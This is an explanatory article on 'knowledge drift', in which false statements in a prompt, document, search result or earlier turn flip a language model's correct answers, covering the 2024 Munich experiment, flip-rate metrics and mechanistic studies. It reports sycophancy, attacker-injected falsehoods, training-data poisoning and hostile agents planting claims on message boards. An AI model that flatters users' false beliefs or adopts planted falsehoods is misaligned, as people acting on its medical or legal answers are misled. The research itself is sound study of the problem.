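# Knowledge drift under misinformation and the trustworthiness of language models in high-stakes question answering

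## What knowledge drift is

Knowledge drift is a failure in which a false statement in the input causes a language model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich introduced the term in a 2024 workshop paper, *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*. In an example from the paper, a model is asked who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* and answers Stanley Kubrick. The researchers then repeat the question after a sentence stating that Alfred Hitchcock directed the film. If the model now answers Hitchcock, it has drifted, since the added sentence is the only difference between the two runs.

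The same thing can happen when people ask a language model about a drug dose or a filing deadline, as they now do, and a wrong answer there can do harm that a wrong film credit would not.

### Stored knowledge and context

A large language model writes text one word or word-piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. That computation uses the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Whatever the model can answer from the weights and the question alone is its stored knowledge, which research papers usually call parametric knowledge. The computation also uses the context, which here means everything in the input besides the question, such as the user's remarks, documents, search results, and earlier turns of the conversation. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) makes the same distinction by time, between what a model learns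 in training and what it is given while answering.

A useful model has to draw on both its stored knowledge and the context. Stored knowledge stops at the date of the training data, and some of it was already out of date by then. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected 512 medical questions whose answers had changed as new reviews of the evidence came out, and eight popular models did better on the older answers than on the current ones. Only the context can supply facts about the case at hand, such as a particular patient's blood results or the contract a lawyer is reading today.

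Models also sometimes underuse good context. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old clinical recommendation together with evidence from the guideline that had revised it. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it into its advice in only 77.9%. Knowledge drift therefore does not prove that models rely too much on context in general. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that blind adherence to the context and exclusive trust in stored knowledge can both be harmful.

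A true update and a fabricated one can look identical. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, reproduce a sentence made up for a test, in which revised clinical guidelines have cut the duration threshold for mania to five days. A real revision would read much the same, and a model without access to the guideline has no way to check whether the change is real.

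### What changes, and what the name gets wrong

Knowledge drift occurs when false information in the context changes a model's answer from correct to wrong, or changes its confidence in an answer, without changing its weights. The name suggests that the weights do change. The Munich researchers write of drift in a model's "internal knowledge structures" and of manipulating its beliefs, but they concede in their conclusion that false prompts do "effectively not change anything about the model's internal knowledge". They propose training a model on the false data as a separate, later study.

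The concession is correct. Deleting the Hitchcock sentence and opening a new conversation returns the model to the state it was in before. There is also some evidence that the model still holds the right answer internally when it gives the wrong one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, asserting a falsehood about each in five phrasings. The model answered wrongly on 29 of the 125 prompts, and in 25 of those 29 the true answer was still readable in its internal activity. This may not hold for other systems, since the test covered one small model and the pattern clustered in questions that took the falsehood for granted.

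The word "drift" can also confuse, because in machine learning it normally refers to changes in the world after a system has been trained. The Munich paper appeared at a workshop on that subject. The workshop's call for papers, *KDD 2024 Discovering Drift Phenomena in Evolving Landscape* (DELTA Workshop, 2024), asks researchers to stop conflating data drift (the inputs change) with concept drift (the right output for a given input changes). Neither happens in the Hitchcock case. The film's director has not changed, and the model's answer changes after one sentence in the prompt rather than over several years. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl, et al., 2026) uses "temporal knowledge drift" for facts that have changed since a model's training, which is closer to the workshop's meaning and has little to do with false prompts.

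Knowledge drift means that a model's right answer has become wrong, which doesn't show whether the model was at fault for changing it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that whether a model should have changed its answer depends on how much support the new claim had at the time, not on the outcome, since the model can't check which answer is correct. By that standard, a model that accepts a well-attributed but fabricated guideline may have reasoned acceptably and still be wrong, whereas a model that accepts a bare assertion has reasoned badly. This seems right as an account of what a good model ought to do, but it doesn't help the person who acts on the answer. For that person's purposes, evaluations need to measure the outcome.

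### Four failures that resemble it

Hallucination is the best known of these. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a hallucinating model to a student guessing on a hard exam question, because it produces a plausible answer instead of admitting uncertainty. Hallucination requires no false input, whereas knowledge drift starts from a question that the model answers correctly on its own.

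*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) repeats a common division of hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, and faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied context or the instructions. The answer "Hitchcock" is a factuality error that agrees with the context, so a checker that only compares the answer with the supplied text would miss it.

Sycophancy overlaps with knowledge drift more than hallucination does. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) gives the usual definition of sycophancy, in which a model aligns its response with the user's stated or inferred beliefs, even when they are illogical or false. If the user brings up Hitchcock, the same wrong answer is an instance of both. But the false claim that causes knowledge drift doesn't have to come from the user. Shapira and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and Anthropic's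 Claude Sonnet 5 and the larger Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions the models had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied only who made the claim. An apparently credible outside source changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did.

In some runs, they also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim was about as effective as before. A tendency to please the user cannot fully explain this, and Shapira and colleagues propose treating factual sycophancy as one case of "in-context updating", the general process by which models revise answers in the light of new input. But an unsupported claim still swayed the models more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

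Training-data poisoning does change a model's weights, because someone places false statements in the text the model trains on and the model learns them. Starting a new conversation removes a false prompt but doesn't undo this training. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studies the process by continuing to train models on controlled doses of falsehood and examining their internal representations at successive stages. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models that had acquired a false fact through further training mostly held to it when a second model argued against it in a debate, while models that had the same fact only in their prompt often dropped it. Facts inserted by directly editing the model also gave way under pressure, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee that a falsehood will persist.

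Outdated knowledge is close to the reverse of knowledge drift, because the error is in the model's stored knowledge rather than in the input. Elbadry and colleagues give the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training data ends in September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it answers Wolf, but the right answer is Shapiro. An accurate document in the context is the remedy. Telling models to distrust their context is therefore an unattractive cure for drift, since it could also lead them to reject documents that would correct outdated knowledge.

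### How the false statement gets in

There are four routes.

- The user makes a false claim, sincerely or not. A patient may report a self-diagnosis as if it were settled.
- A document that someone supplies contains the error. Linzmayer and Elhadad point to diagnostic mistakes that clinicians copy forward from one progress note to the next until they read as confirmed history.
- A search brings the error back. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means that they fetch documents from a collection or the web and place them in the context before answering. Even questions with one clear answer can return conflicting pages from Google, as *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* shows.
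- An earlier turn of the conversation contains it. The user may have challenged a correct answer, or the model may have made a mistake that now sits in the context of everything after it. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* cites several studies in which models went along with false suggestions and compounded the errors over later turns.

The routes differ mostly in who could notice the false information. A user who makes a false claim at least knows the claim is there, but perhaps nobody will ever look at a wrong line deep in a medical record or at text that an attacker inserts into the question before it reaches the model. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) examines the attacker case. The route may affect the model itself less than one would expect. Shapira and colleagues found that most models shifted nearly as much when users merely reported that a lookup tool had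 returned some answer as when the tool returned it directly.

### Clean accuracy and flip rate

To measure knowledge drift, researchers ask each question twice, once alone and once with a false statement. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when they are asked alone. Its clean accuracy is 80%. If 40 of those 80 answers become wrong when the false statements are added, the flip rate is 40 divided by 80, or 50%. The calculation excludes the 20 questions that the model got wrong at the start, because those answers could not turn from correct to wrong. Papers often call the flip rate the attack success rate, even when no attacker is involved.

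A targeted flip is a flip to the wrong answer that the false statement supports. If 36 of the 40 lost answers went to that option, the targeted flip rate is 36 out of 80, or 45%. The other four flips look more like general disturbance than like the model adopting the claim.

Average accuracy can rise even when many right answers flip to wrong ones. *MedMisBench*, by Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), is a medical test built on such pairs of questions. In one part of it, the prompt contained a true statement for the right option and false ones for all the wrong options. On a set of expert-level questions, average accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.3% because the true statements corrected many answers that had been wrong. But the flip rate on the same questions was 25.5%, meaning that about a quarter of the answers that had been right became wrong.

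One weakness of the flip rate is that models often vary their answers from one run to the next. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 444 questions that a 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had answered correctly once, and asked them again without a false statement. The model got 20.5% wrong. Some of its first answers were presumably lucky guesses rather than stored knowledge. With a false statement, the flip rate was 73.9% or 87.6%, depending on the type of statement, so the effect is real and large, but a flip rate of 20% from a model like this one would be very weak evidence of drift. Targeted flips are less affected by this variation. Only 5.2% of the repeat answers matched the targeted option by chance, compared with 69.4% and 86.0% with the false statements.

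### Confidence

Knowledge drift includes changes in a model's confidence, which is only useful if it is calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Calibration is measured over many answers, so a single confident mistake doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. The confidence may be a figure the model gives when asked, or one that researchers compute from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, 90 of them right, and false statements then flip half of the right ones. If its confidence stays at 90%, only about 45% of the answers are now right, and a user who had learned to trust that figure on ordinary questions has no warning that it is no longer accurate.

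### What makes a question high-stakes

How much this matters depends on the question, most obviously on how much harm a wrong answer can do. Zhou and colleagues had 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries review responses from misled models, and the panel identified serious potential harm in 38.2% of the cases. That figure describes how bad such errors can be once they occur, not how often they occur in ordinary use.

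How hard the answer is to check also matters. Anyone can look up the director of a famous film in seconds. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together usually doesn't know the answer and may not know the subject well enough to spot an error, especially since Linzmayer and Elhadad note that a corrupted answer can look just like a clean one.

Finally, some mistakes are easier to correct than others. An editor can correct a wrong film credit in an article within hours, and a lawyer who finds a bad citation in a draft can remove it. But once a patient has swallowed the wrong dose or a deadline for appeal has passed, learning the right answer may make no difference.

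## The experiment that named the effect

The Hitchcock example comes from *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, a twelve-page workshop paper by Alina Fastowski and Gjergji Kasneci from August 2024. Newer models have replaced all four that they tested, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The experimental design is still relevant, and the paper's two headline figures are easy to misread.

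### How it worked

Fastowski and Kasneci tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. The models had to answer factual questions reasonably well without extra training. They also had to provide the probability of each word in the answer, so that the researchers could measure uncertainty as well as accuracy.

The experiment used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions that comes with texts containing the answers. Each model received each question alone, without the texts, and was told to reply with only the exact answer. GPT-4o got 79.0% right, GPT-3.5 72.1%, Mistral-7B 50.2% and LLaMA-2-13B 42.8%. The rest of the experiment tested each model only on the questions it had answered correctly, about 790 for GPT-4o and 428 for LLaMA-2-13B.

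Fastowski and Kasneci then asked these questions again with a sentence before each one. In one condition, the sentence was a falsehood about the subject of the question, like the claim about Hitchcock. In another, it was unrelated to the question (their example mentions the development of video recorders in the 1960s). To test repetition, they put the false sentence before the question once, twice, five times or ten times.

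They also tried two instructions. One asked for an "exact" answer, just to keep replies short. The other asked for a "true and exact" answer, to discourage the model from going along with the false sentence. They averaged the results over ten runs.

### What happened to the answers

The table shows the percentage of each model's originally correct answers that stayed correct. The figure before the slash is for the plain instruction, and the one after it is for the instruction that stressed truth.

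| Added before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7 / 98.6 | 98.2 / 97.1 | 100 / 98.4 | 82.9 / 81.5 |
| Unrelated sentence | 95.8 / 94.0 | 91.4 / 90.8 | 86.6 / 84.6 | 73.4 / 70.6 |
| False sentence, once | 92.1 / 93.4 | 78.1 / 86.3 | 51.6 / 53.9 | 35.9 / 36.4 |
| False sentence, twice | 75.9 / 85.3 | 64.2 / 73.9 | 35.2 / 37.6 | 23.1 / 26.9 |
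| False sentence, 5 times | 71.0 / 82.0 | 59.2 / 67.8 | 28.7 / 30.4 | 18.2 / 20.3 |
| False sentence, 10 times | 68.7 / 81.0 | 57.8 / 67.1 | 26.5 / 30.1 | 15.8 / 17.7 |

GPT-4o held up best. Under the plain instruction, its accuracy fell from 98.7% with nothing added to 92.1% after one false sentence and 68.7% after ten. LLaMA-2-13B fell from 82.9% to 35.9% and then to 15.8%. The paper reports LLaMA-2-13B's full drop as 80.9% of its starting accuracy, which is 67.1 percentage points.

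The top row repeats questions that the model had just answered correctly, with nothing added, but only Mistral-7B scored 100%, and only under the plain instruction. LLaMA-2-13B got about 17% of these questions wrong, so part of its loss in the other rows is ordinary variation between runs, of the kind that Linzmayer and Elhadad later saw in their medical test.

Any extra sentence also does some damage. Mistral-7B lost 48.4 points after one false sentence, but it lost 13.4 after an unrelated one, so the falsehood can't account for the whole drop. Under the truth-stressing instruction, a single false sentence did hardly more harm to GPT-4o than an unrelated one. The model kept 93.4% of its answers after the false sentence and 94.0% after the unrelated one.

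Repeating the false sentence did much more damage. Under the plain instruction, GPT-4o lost 6.6 points from the first copy and another 16.2 from the second. The other three models lost the most from the first copy, but still lost between 12.8 and 16.4 points from the second. No model lost more than 2.4 points from copies six to ten combined. The paper reports no runs that repeat the unrelated sentence, so it's hard to say how much of the damage comes from the falsehood and how much from the oddness of a repetitive prompt. The oddness probably matters little for GPT-4o, since it lost only 2.9 points from one unrelated sentence.

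The instruction to answer truthfully helped the stronger models far more than the weaker ones. After ten false sentences, it raised accuracy by 12.3 points for GPT-4o and 9.3 for GPT-3.5, but only by 3.6 for Mistral-7B and 1.9 for LLaMA-2-13B. But every model did slightly worse with the instruction when nothing was added or when the added sentence was unrelated.

### Three measures of uncertainty

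Fastowski and Kasneci calculated three measures from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an invented example, a model answers "Stanley Kubrick", and each name is one token. The model gives "Stanley" a probability of 0.9 and "Alfred" 0.1. After "Stanley", it gives "Kubrick" 0.8 and "Kramer", the surname of another director, 0.2.

Token probability is the average probability of the tokens that the model actually wrote. With n tokens, whose probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it is

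Token probability = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n = (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85

A value of 1 would mean complete certainty. Perplexity uses the same probabilities but averages their logarithms, and it rises as certainty falls:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n) = exp(−(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8) / 2) ≈ 1.18

Perplexity is 1 when the model is completely certain and 2 when it chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step. Because of the logarithms, one very improbable token affects perplexity more than it affects token probability.

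Entropy also includes the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. Fastowski and Kasneci used the ten most probable candidates at each position. If pₜᵢ is the probability of candidate i at position t, then

Entropy = −(1/n) Σₜ Σᵢ pₜᵢ ln pₜᵢ

In the example, the first position contributes −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 and the second −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50. The average entropy is about 0.41, and complete certainty would give 0. If four surnames had shared the remaining 0.2 equally at the second position, instead of "Kramer" having it all, the average entropy would be about 0.55, while token probability and perplexity would stay the same.

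All three measure uncertainty about words, which isn't quite the same as uncertainty about facts. A model that divides its probability between "Kubrick" and "Stanley Kubrick" scores as uncertain even though both answers are right. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about the facts. If a model gives "Alfred" a probability of 0.5 and then "Hitchcock" a probability close to 1, its token probability is about 0.75, even though it gave the full name a probability of only about 0.5.

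### The two headline figures

According to the abstract, uncertainty can rise by up to 56.6% when false information leads a model to answer wrongly, and repeating the false information can then bring it down to 52.8% below its level on untainted prompts. Both figures are relative changes, so if entropy on untainted prompts were 0.20, it would rise to about 0.31 and then fall to about 0.09. The abstract doesn't connect either figure to a particular model or measure, and neither describes a typical result.

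Whether a false sentence raises a model's uncertainty depends on the comparison. The paper's tables use the model's uncertainty when it answers correctly with nothing added as the baseline. Wrong answers are generally less certain than that, including the occasional mistakes that models make without any false sentence. But Fastowski and Kasneci also noticed that wrong answers after a false sentence were more certain than those ordinary mistakes. They think the wrong answers probably repeat the false sentence, which makes the model overconfident.

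As the false sentence was repeated, all four models became steadily more certain of their wrong answers, while uncertainty about right answers levelled off. But these trends compare averages over different sets of questions. GPT-4o got roughly 62 of its 790 questions wrong after one false sentence and 247 after ten, so the later wrong-answer average includes many questions that the earlier one doesn't.

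Fastowski and Kasneci concluded that uncertainty is unsuitable for detecting false prompts, because it falls when the falsehood has been most effective. However, in later work from the Munich group, Fastowski and colleagues report that classifiers trained on uncertainty can often detect an attacked question.

### Why unrelated sentences cause doubt but few errors

Unrelated sentences produced the highest uncertainty, especially for wrong answers, but caused far fewer errors than false sentences. Fastowski and Kasneci attribute this to relevance, since irrelevant material confuses the model but doesn't target the knowledge the question requires.

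The Hitchcock sentence names a director, which makes one wrong answer more probable. If that answer becomes more probable than "Kubrick", the model may give it with some confidence. The sentence about video recorders names no director, so "Kubrick" usually remains the most probable answer. When the model does get such a question wrong, the probabilities are likely to be more evenly divided, because no single alternative had the same support. There may also be a selection effect. If an irrelevant sentence changes an answer, the model was probably already unsure of it, and such questions would make up most of the errors in that condition. The paper doesn't test this.

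### Weak points of the design

Fastowski and Kasneci used a crude grading method that counted a reply as right if it contained the reference answer, so "Chicago, Illinois" would match "Chicago". This mostly works with short replies, but if the reference were "Stanley Kubrick", the wrong reply "Alfred Hitchcock, not Stanley Kubrick" would pass and the correct reply "Kubrick" would fail. The method also can't separate targeted flips from other errors or from refusals. The researchers suppose that the wrong answers mostly repeat the false sentence, but they don't count how many do.

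Some of the uncertainty figures are based on very few answers. With nothing added, GPT-4o got only about 10 of its 790 questions wrong in a run, and Mistral-7B got none wrong under the plain instruction. Comparisons between models are also imprecise because each model had its own set of questions, as Fastowski and Kasneci acknowledge. LLaMA-2-13B's 428 questions were probably easier on average than GPT-4o's 790. If so, the table understates the gap between the two models.

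The introduction mentions healthcare, law and education as fields where reliability matters, but the experiment covers only trivia. Questions that a model has just answered from memory also tend to concern well-known facts. *Battling Misinformation* (2025), a study of open models confronted with false claims, found that attacks work better on obscure information. How well most of its models detected a false claim also varied with how confidently the claim was worded. Rates measured with flat assertions about famous films may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles false claims about an obscure drug interaction.

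A more basic problem is that the prompt doesn't specify whether the model should trust the added sentence. A person given a statement and then a question about it might assume this was a reading exercise and answer "Hitchcock". The truth-stressing instruction makes that interpretation less likely. With it, GPT-4o recovered 12.3 of the 30 points it had lost after ten copies, so a substantial part of its apparent drift may have come from uncertainty about the task. LLaMA-2-13B recovered only 1.9 of 67.1 points, which could mean that it relied heavily on the sentence or that it made little use of the word "true".

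Tests of this kind also measure only one aspect of how secure an answer is. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci later argued in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* that changing the prompt reveals only the weakness that outside input triggers. They proposed a score that also considers how a model's answers respond to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens.

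### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the exact experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), which asked five models 1,827 questions about news events from before their knowledge cutoffs and added a short news-style passage supporting a wrong answer. Unlike the 2024 prompt, this one covered conflicts between the passage and the model's own knowledge, telling the model to use both and give the answer it believed correct. GPT-5.1 still gave the planted answer 42.7% of the time and o4-mini 33.9%, while DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 Mini each gave it around 80% of the time.

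These results don't show that newer models are worse than GPT-4o. They include questions the models couldn't answer unaided, so they aren't flip rates. A fluent passage is also more persuasive than one bare sentence. The results do avoid the grading problem, because Lai and Huang counted planted answers separately from refusals and other errors.

Their study also shows how much the instruction matters. In another version of the prompt, they told the models to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or abstain. On questions the models had answered correctly without a passage, this raised the rate of planted answers by 37.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 60.4 for o4-mini. The passages were identical in both versions, so a drift rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

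The evidence on repetition is mixed. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four small models a simulated social media feed in which one claim appeared five times, and asked them to rate claims from 1 to 7. Google's Gemma-3-4b rated repeated claims as truer than new ones. Qwen2.5-7B did too, but it also rated them as more interesting and important, which suggests a general effect of familiarity. Llama-3.1-8B showed a small increase in truth ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed none. These results are a reason not to assume that ten copies would sway every current model, but they don't overturn the 2024 result, because rating a claim is a different task from answering a question.

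Repetition mattered in an experiment from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), in which language models arranged meetings through shared message boards while hostile participants falsely claimed that someone was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which a model had accepted the claim and asked the question again. With the whole conversation in the context, 58% of the responses were still false. Removing the single most influential message only reduced this to 50%, because other messages made the same claim. Removing those repeated claims as well reduced it to 2%.

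## Why a model gives up a correct answer, and whether it returns to it

A model needs to be able to change its answers based on context, because otherwise a prompt couldn't correct its outdated knowledge. This ability also lets false statements mislead the model, so its reliability depends heavily on how much weight it gives to claims it can't check.

### How far a false statement should move an answer

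Bayes' rule is a standard way to work this out. The numbers in this illustration are made up. A reader thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that Kubrick directed *2001*, which is a probability of 90%. Then she reads that Hitchcock directed it. She reckons that she would be three times as likely to come across this sentence if it were true as if it were false. That figure of 3 is the likelihood ratio, and she divides her odds by it:

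9 / 3 = 3, so the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%

She is less sure than before but still answers "Kubrick". Suppose she then finds the sentence in four more places. If each writer had checked the credits independently, she should divide by 3 each time:

9 / 3⁵ = 9 / 243 = 1 / 27, so the odds are 1 to 27, or about 4%

She should now answer "Hitchcock". But if the four later sentences are copies of the first, they would appear whether or not the first was true. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so she should stay at 75%.

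In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, GPT-4o's accuracy kept falling after the first copy of the false sentence, although the later copies added no evidence. It then levelled off near 69%, whereas a reader who started with odds of 9 to 1 on the correct answer and counted ten copies as independent would end up giving it a probability of about 0.015%. Accuracy over many questions isn't the same as a probability for one question, and GPT-4o's starting odds on some answers may have been far higher than 9 to 1. Even so, ten independent statements of this strength would overturn any odds below about 59,000 to 1. This calculation is a standard for a careful reader and doesn't describe what the models compute.

 

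Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a steeper version of this pattern in Pythia, a family of open research models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. Stating the false capital twice made every model prefer it on 85% to 97% of prompts. Four or eight copies added little because the rate was already so high.

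### What training contributes

Training may lead a model to give up a correct answer in two ways. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions, many of which involve supplied text, such as summarising a report. The model may learn to treat whatever comes before a question as material for the answer. Developers also use preference training, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues as showing that assistants can favour agreeing with a user over being truthful.

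Neither explanation can be complete, because the Pythia models had neither kind of training and still follow false statements. A habit of pleasing people also does not easily explain Shapira and colleagues' finding that a credible outside source sways models more than the user's own belief.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after this later training. Across six kinds of fact, they measured how often each model gave the answer from its stored knowledge despite a false statement. On average, later training lowered that share by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 models. In the Ministral-3 family, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions and lowered it by 5.0 in the reasoning versions. On questions about book authors alone, the share fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose by 61.6 in the Ministral-3 instruction model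 of the same size.

Later training therefore has a large effect, but the direction of that effect depends on the model. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of instruction training and preference training. It also used plain text instead of the chat format and allowed only ten tokens for an answer, so the results may not apply to ordinary chat, especially for reasoning models.

### Recalling and copying

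Another explanation involves attention heads, components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model writes the next one. On this account, some heads help retrieve "Kubrick" from stored knowledge while others copy "Hitchcock" from the prompt, and the model tends to write whichever name ends up more probable.

Researchers have tested this by altering the network and checking whether the answers change. Yu and colleagues did so in 2023, as *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) recounts. They identified heads that promoted one answer or the other, then scaled what those heads contributed so that the model gave more answers from the context. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes several later interventions:

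- Jin and colleagues removed selected heads to make a model rely more on its memory or more on the context.
- Ortu and colleagues edited attention patterns, which determine how much a head draws on each earlier word.
- Minder and colleagues trained models to choose between context and prior knowledge, and found a single direction in one layer's activity that worked like a dial for that choice.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the central result, that changing the strength of attention heads changes the proportion of true and false answers. This is good evidence that the heads help cause the outcome.

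A head's role can change with how the falsehood is presented. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) switched heads off and measured the effect on the answers. Half of the heads that most strongly promoted the context's answer when the falsehood was a single substituted statement did the opposite when it was a coherent passage. Removing the "copying heads" could therefore strengthen the effect of a falsehood that is worded differently. Recall, which a defence against drift needs, may also be harder to induce than copying, as the subtitle of *To Copy or Not to Copy* reports.

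Some models appear to copy an answer largely regardless of what the sentence containing it means. Fouilhé and colleagues turned the false statement into a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London". The denial had little effect on the smallest Pythia model, which suggests that the model was mostly repeating the city named in the sentence. In the largest Pythia model, the denial cut the preference for the false capital by 42 percentage points.

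How well a model knows a fact also affects whether it gives up a correct answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that when stored knowledge and context compete, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a fact's popularity cuts the odds of following the context by 31% to 40%. Similarly, Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models kept the right capital more often for frequently mentioned countries. Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, showed no such relationship, although larger models generally relied more on stored knowledge.

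These tendencies can disappear when the prompt changes slightly. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0.0% of the time when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, and 95.0% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Irrelevant text had similarly erratic effects. A passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate in some other models by as much as 38.8 points. It is therefore risky to conclude from one prompt that a model generally relies on its memory or on its context.

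### Recognising a falsehood and resisting it

A model might give in because it can't tell that the statement is false. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, tested this with machine-written false passages based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. They first asked each model the question without a passage to see whether it knew the answer. Then they showed it a false passage and asked whether the passage was misinformation.

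Knowing the correct answer helped models recognise false passages, but they often recognised them without it. GPT-4o recognised 91.4% of passages with simple factual errors when it knew the answer and 88.2% when it didn't. Qwen2.5-72B recognised 57.2% and 43.8%. Peng and colleagues conclude that models can spot falsehoods from inconsistencies in the text. Some passages may have made this easy. One category attached future dates to its claims, and GPT-4o recognised about 99% of the simple passages in that category whether or not it knew the fact.

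These scores cover only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would score 100%. Qwen2.5-3B scored 73.5% on simple factual errors that it had the knowledge to recognise, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.2%. That looks more like a difference in the tendency to call passages misinformation than in the ability to recognise it. Comparing one model's scores on known and unknown facts is more informative, because a general tendency to call passages misinformation would raise both.

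A second test came closer to knowledge drift. Peng and colleagues repeated multiple-choice questions that models had already answered correctly, this time adding a false passage. On simple facts, the models relied on their stored knowledge over the passage less than 20% of the time. Several of the models had recognised most false passages when asked to judge them, so a model that can detect a falsehood evidently won't always use that ability when answering a question.

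The models did better when they received a true passage alongside the false one, and larger models favoured the true passage more strongly. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that models are better at comparing claims than at judging one alone. A simpler explanation may be that the true passage gives the model a correct answer to copy.

### What happens after the model gives in

A flip rate doesn't show what a model will answer next, so Dutta and colleagues designed a test called Knowledge Answer Divergence to find out. They asked 1,500 factual questions, each in two wordings. A model had to answer both correctly before the test continued, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Even the best of their eight small models did this on only 20.9% of the questions.

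The user then pressures the model for up to four turns. The user first contradicts the model and gives a plausible false answer, then asserts that answer confidently, then insists on it, and finally claims that a trusted reference confirms it. The pressure stops as soon as the model states the false answer. The test counts only these targeted flips, not refusals or other wrong answers.

At that point, the researchers save the conversation and continue it in several ways, starting each time from the saved copy. In one version, the user asks the model to set aside the earlier claims and answer again from its own knowledge. In another, the researchers ask the question in a new conversation. Other versions offer multiple-choice options, insert unrelated exchanges or reword the question.

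The table gives the main results. The last two columns show the share of adopted false answers after which the model answered correctly.

| Model | Eligible questions | Adopted the false answer | Correct in same conversation | Correct in new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
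| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 22 | 90.9% | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100.0% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B adopted the false answer at similar rates, 95.8% and 92.5%. But when asked again in the same conversation, Llama answered correctly in only 8.0% of cases, while DeepSeek did so in all 62 of its cases. The comparison isn't exact because the two models had different sets of eligible questions. DeepSeek may also have copied its own first answer, which was still in the conversation. It scored lower in a new conversation, partly because three of its eight failures gave the accepted answer inside a sentence and were marked wrong for not giving the answer alone.

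The last two columns also differ in how the final question is worded. Dutta and colleagues therefore ran a matched control on 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer. The final request, worded the same way each time, told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard prior claims. With the full history, the model got 16 of 46 right. With a history containing only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it got 42 right. Of the 30 failures with the full history, only 17 gave the planted answer.

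The same comparison showed much smaller differences in two other models. Qwen 3.5 4B got 27 of 31 right with the full history and 30 with the neutral one, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B got 30 of 34 right with the full history and 33 with the neutral one. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the control establishes a strong effect of history for only one model.

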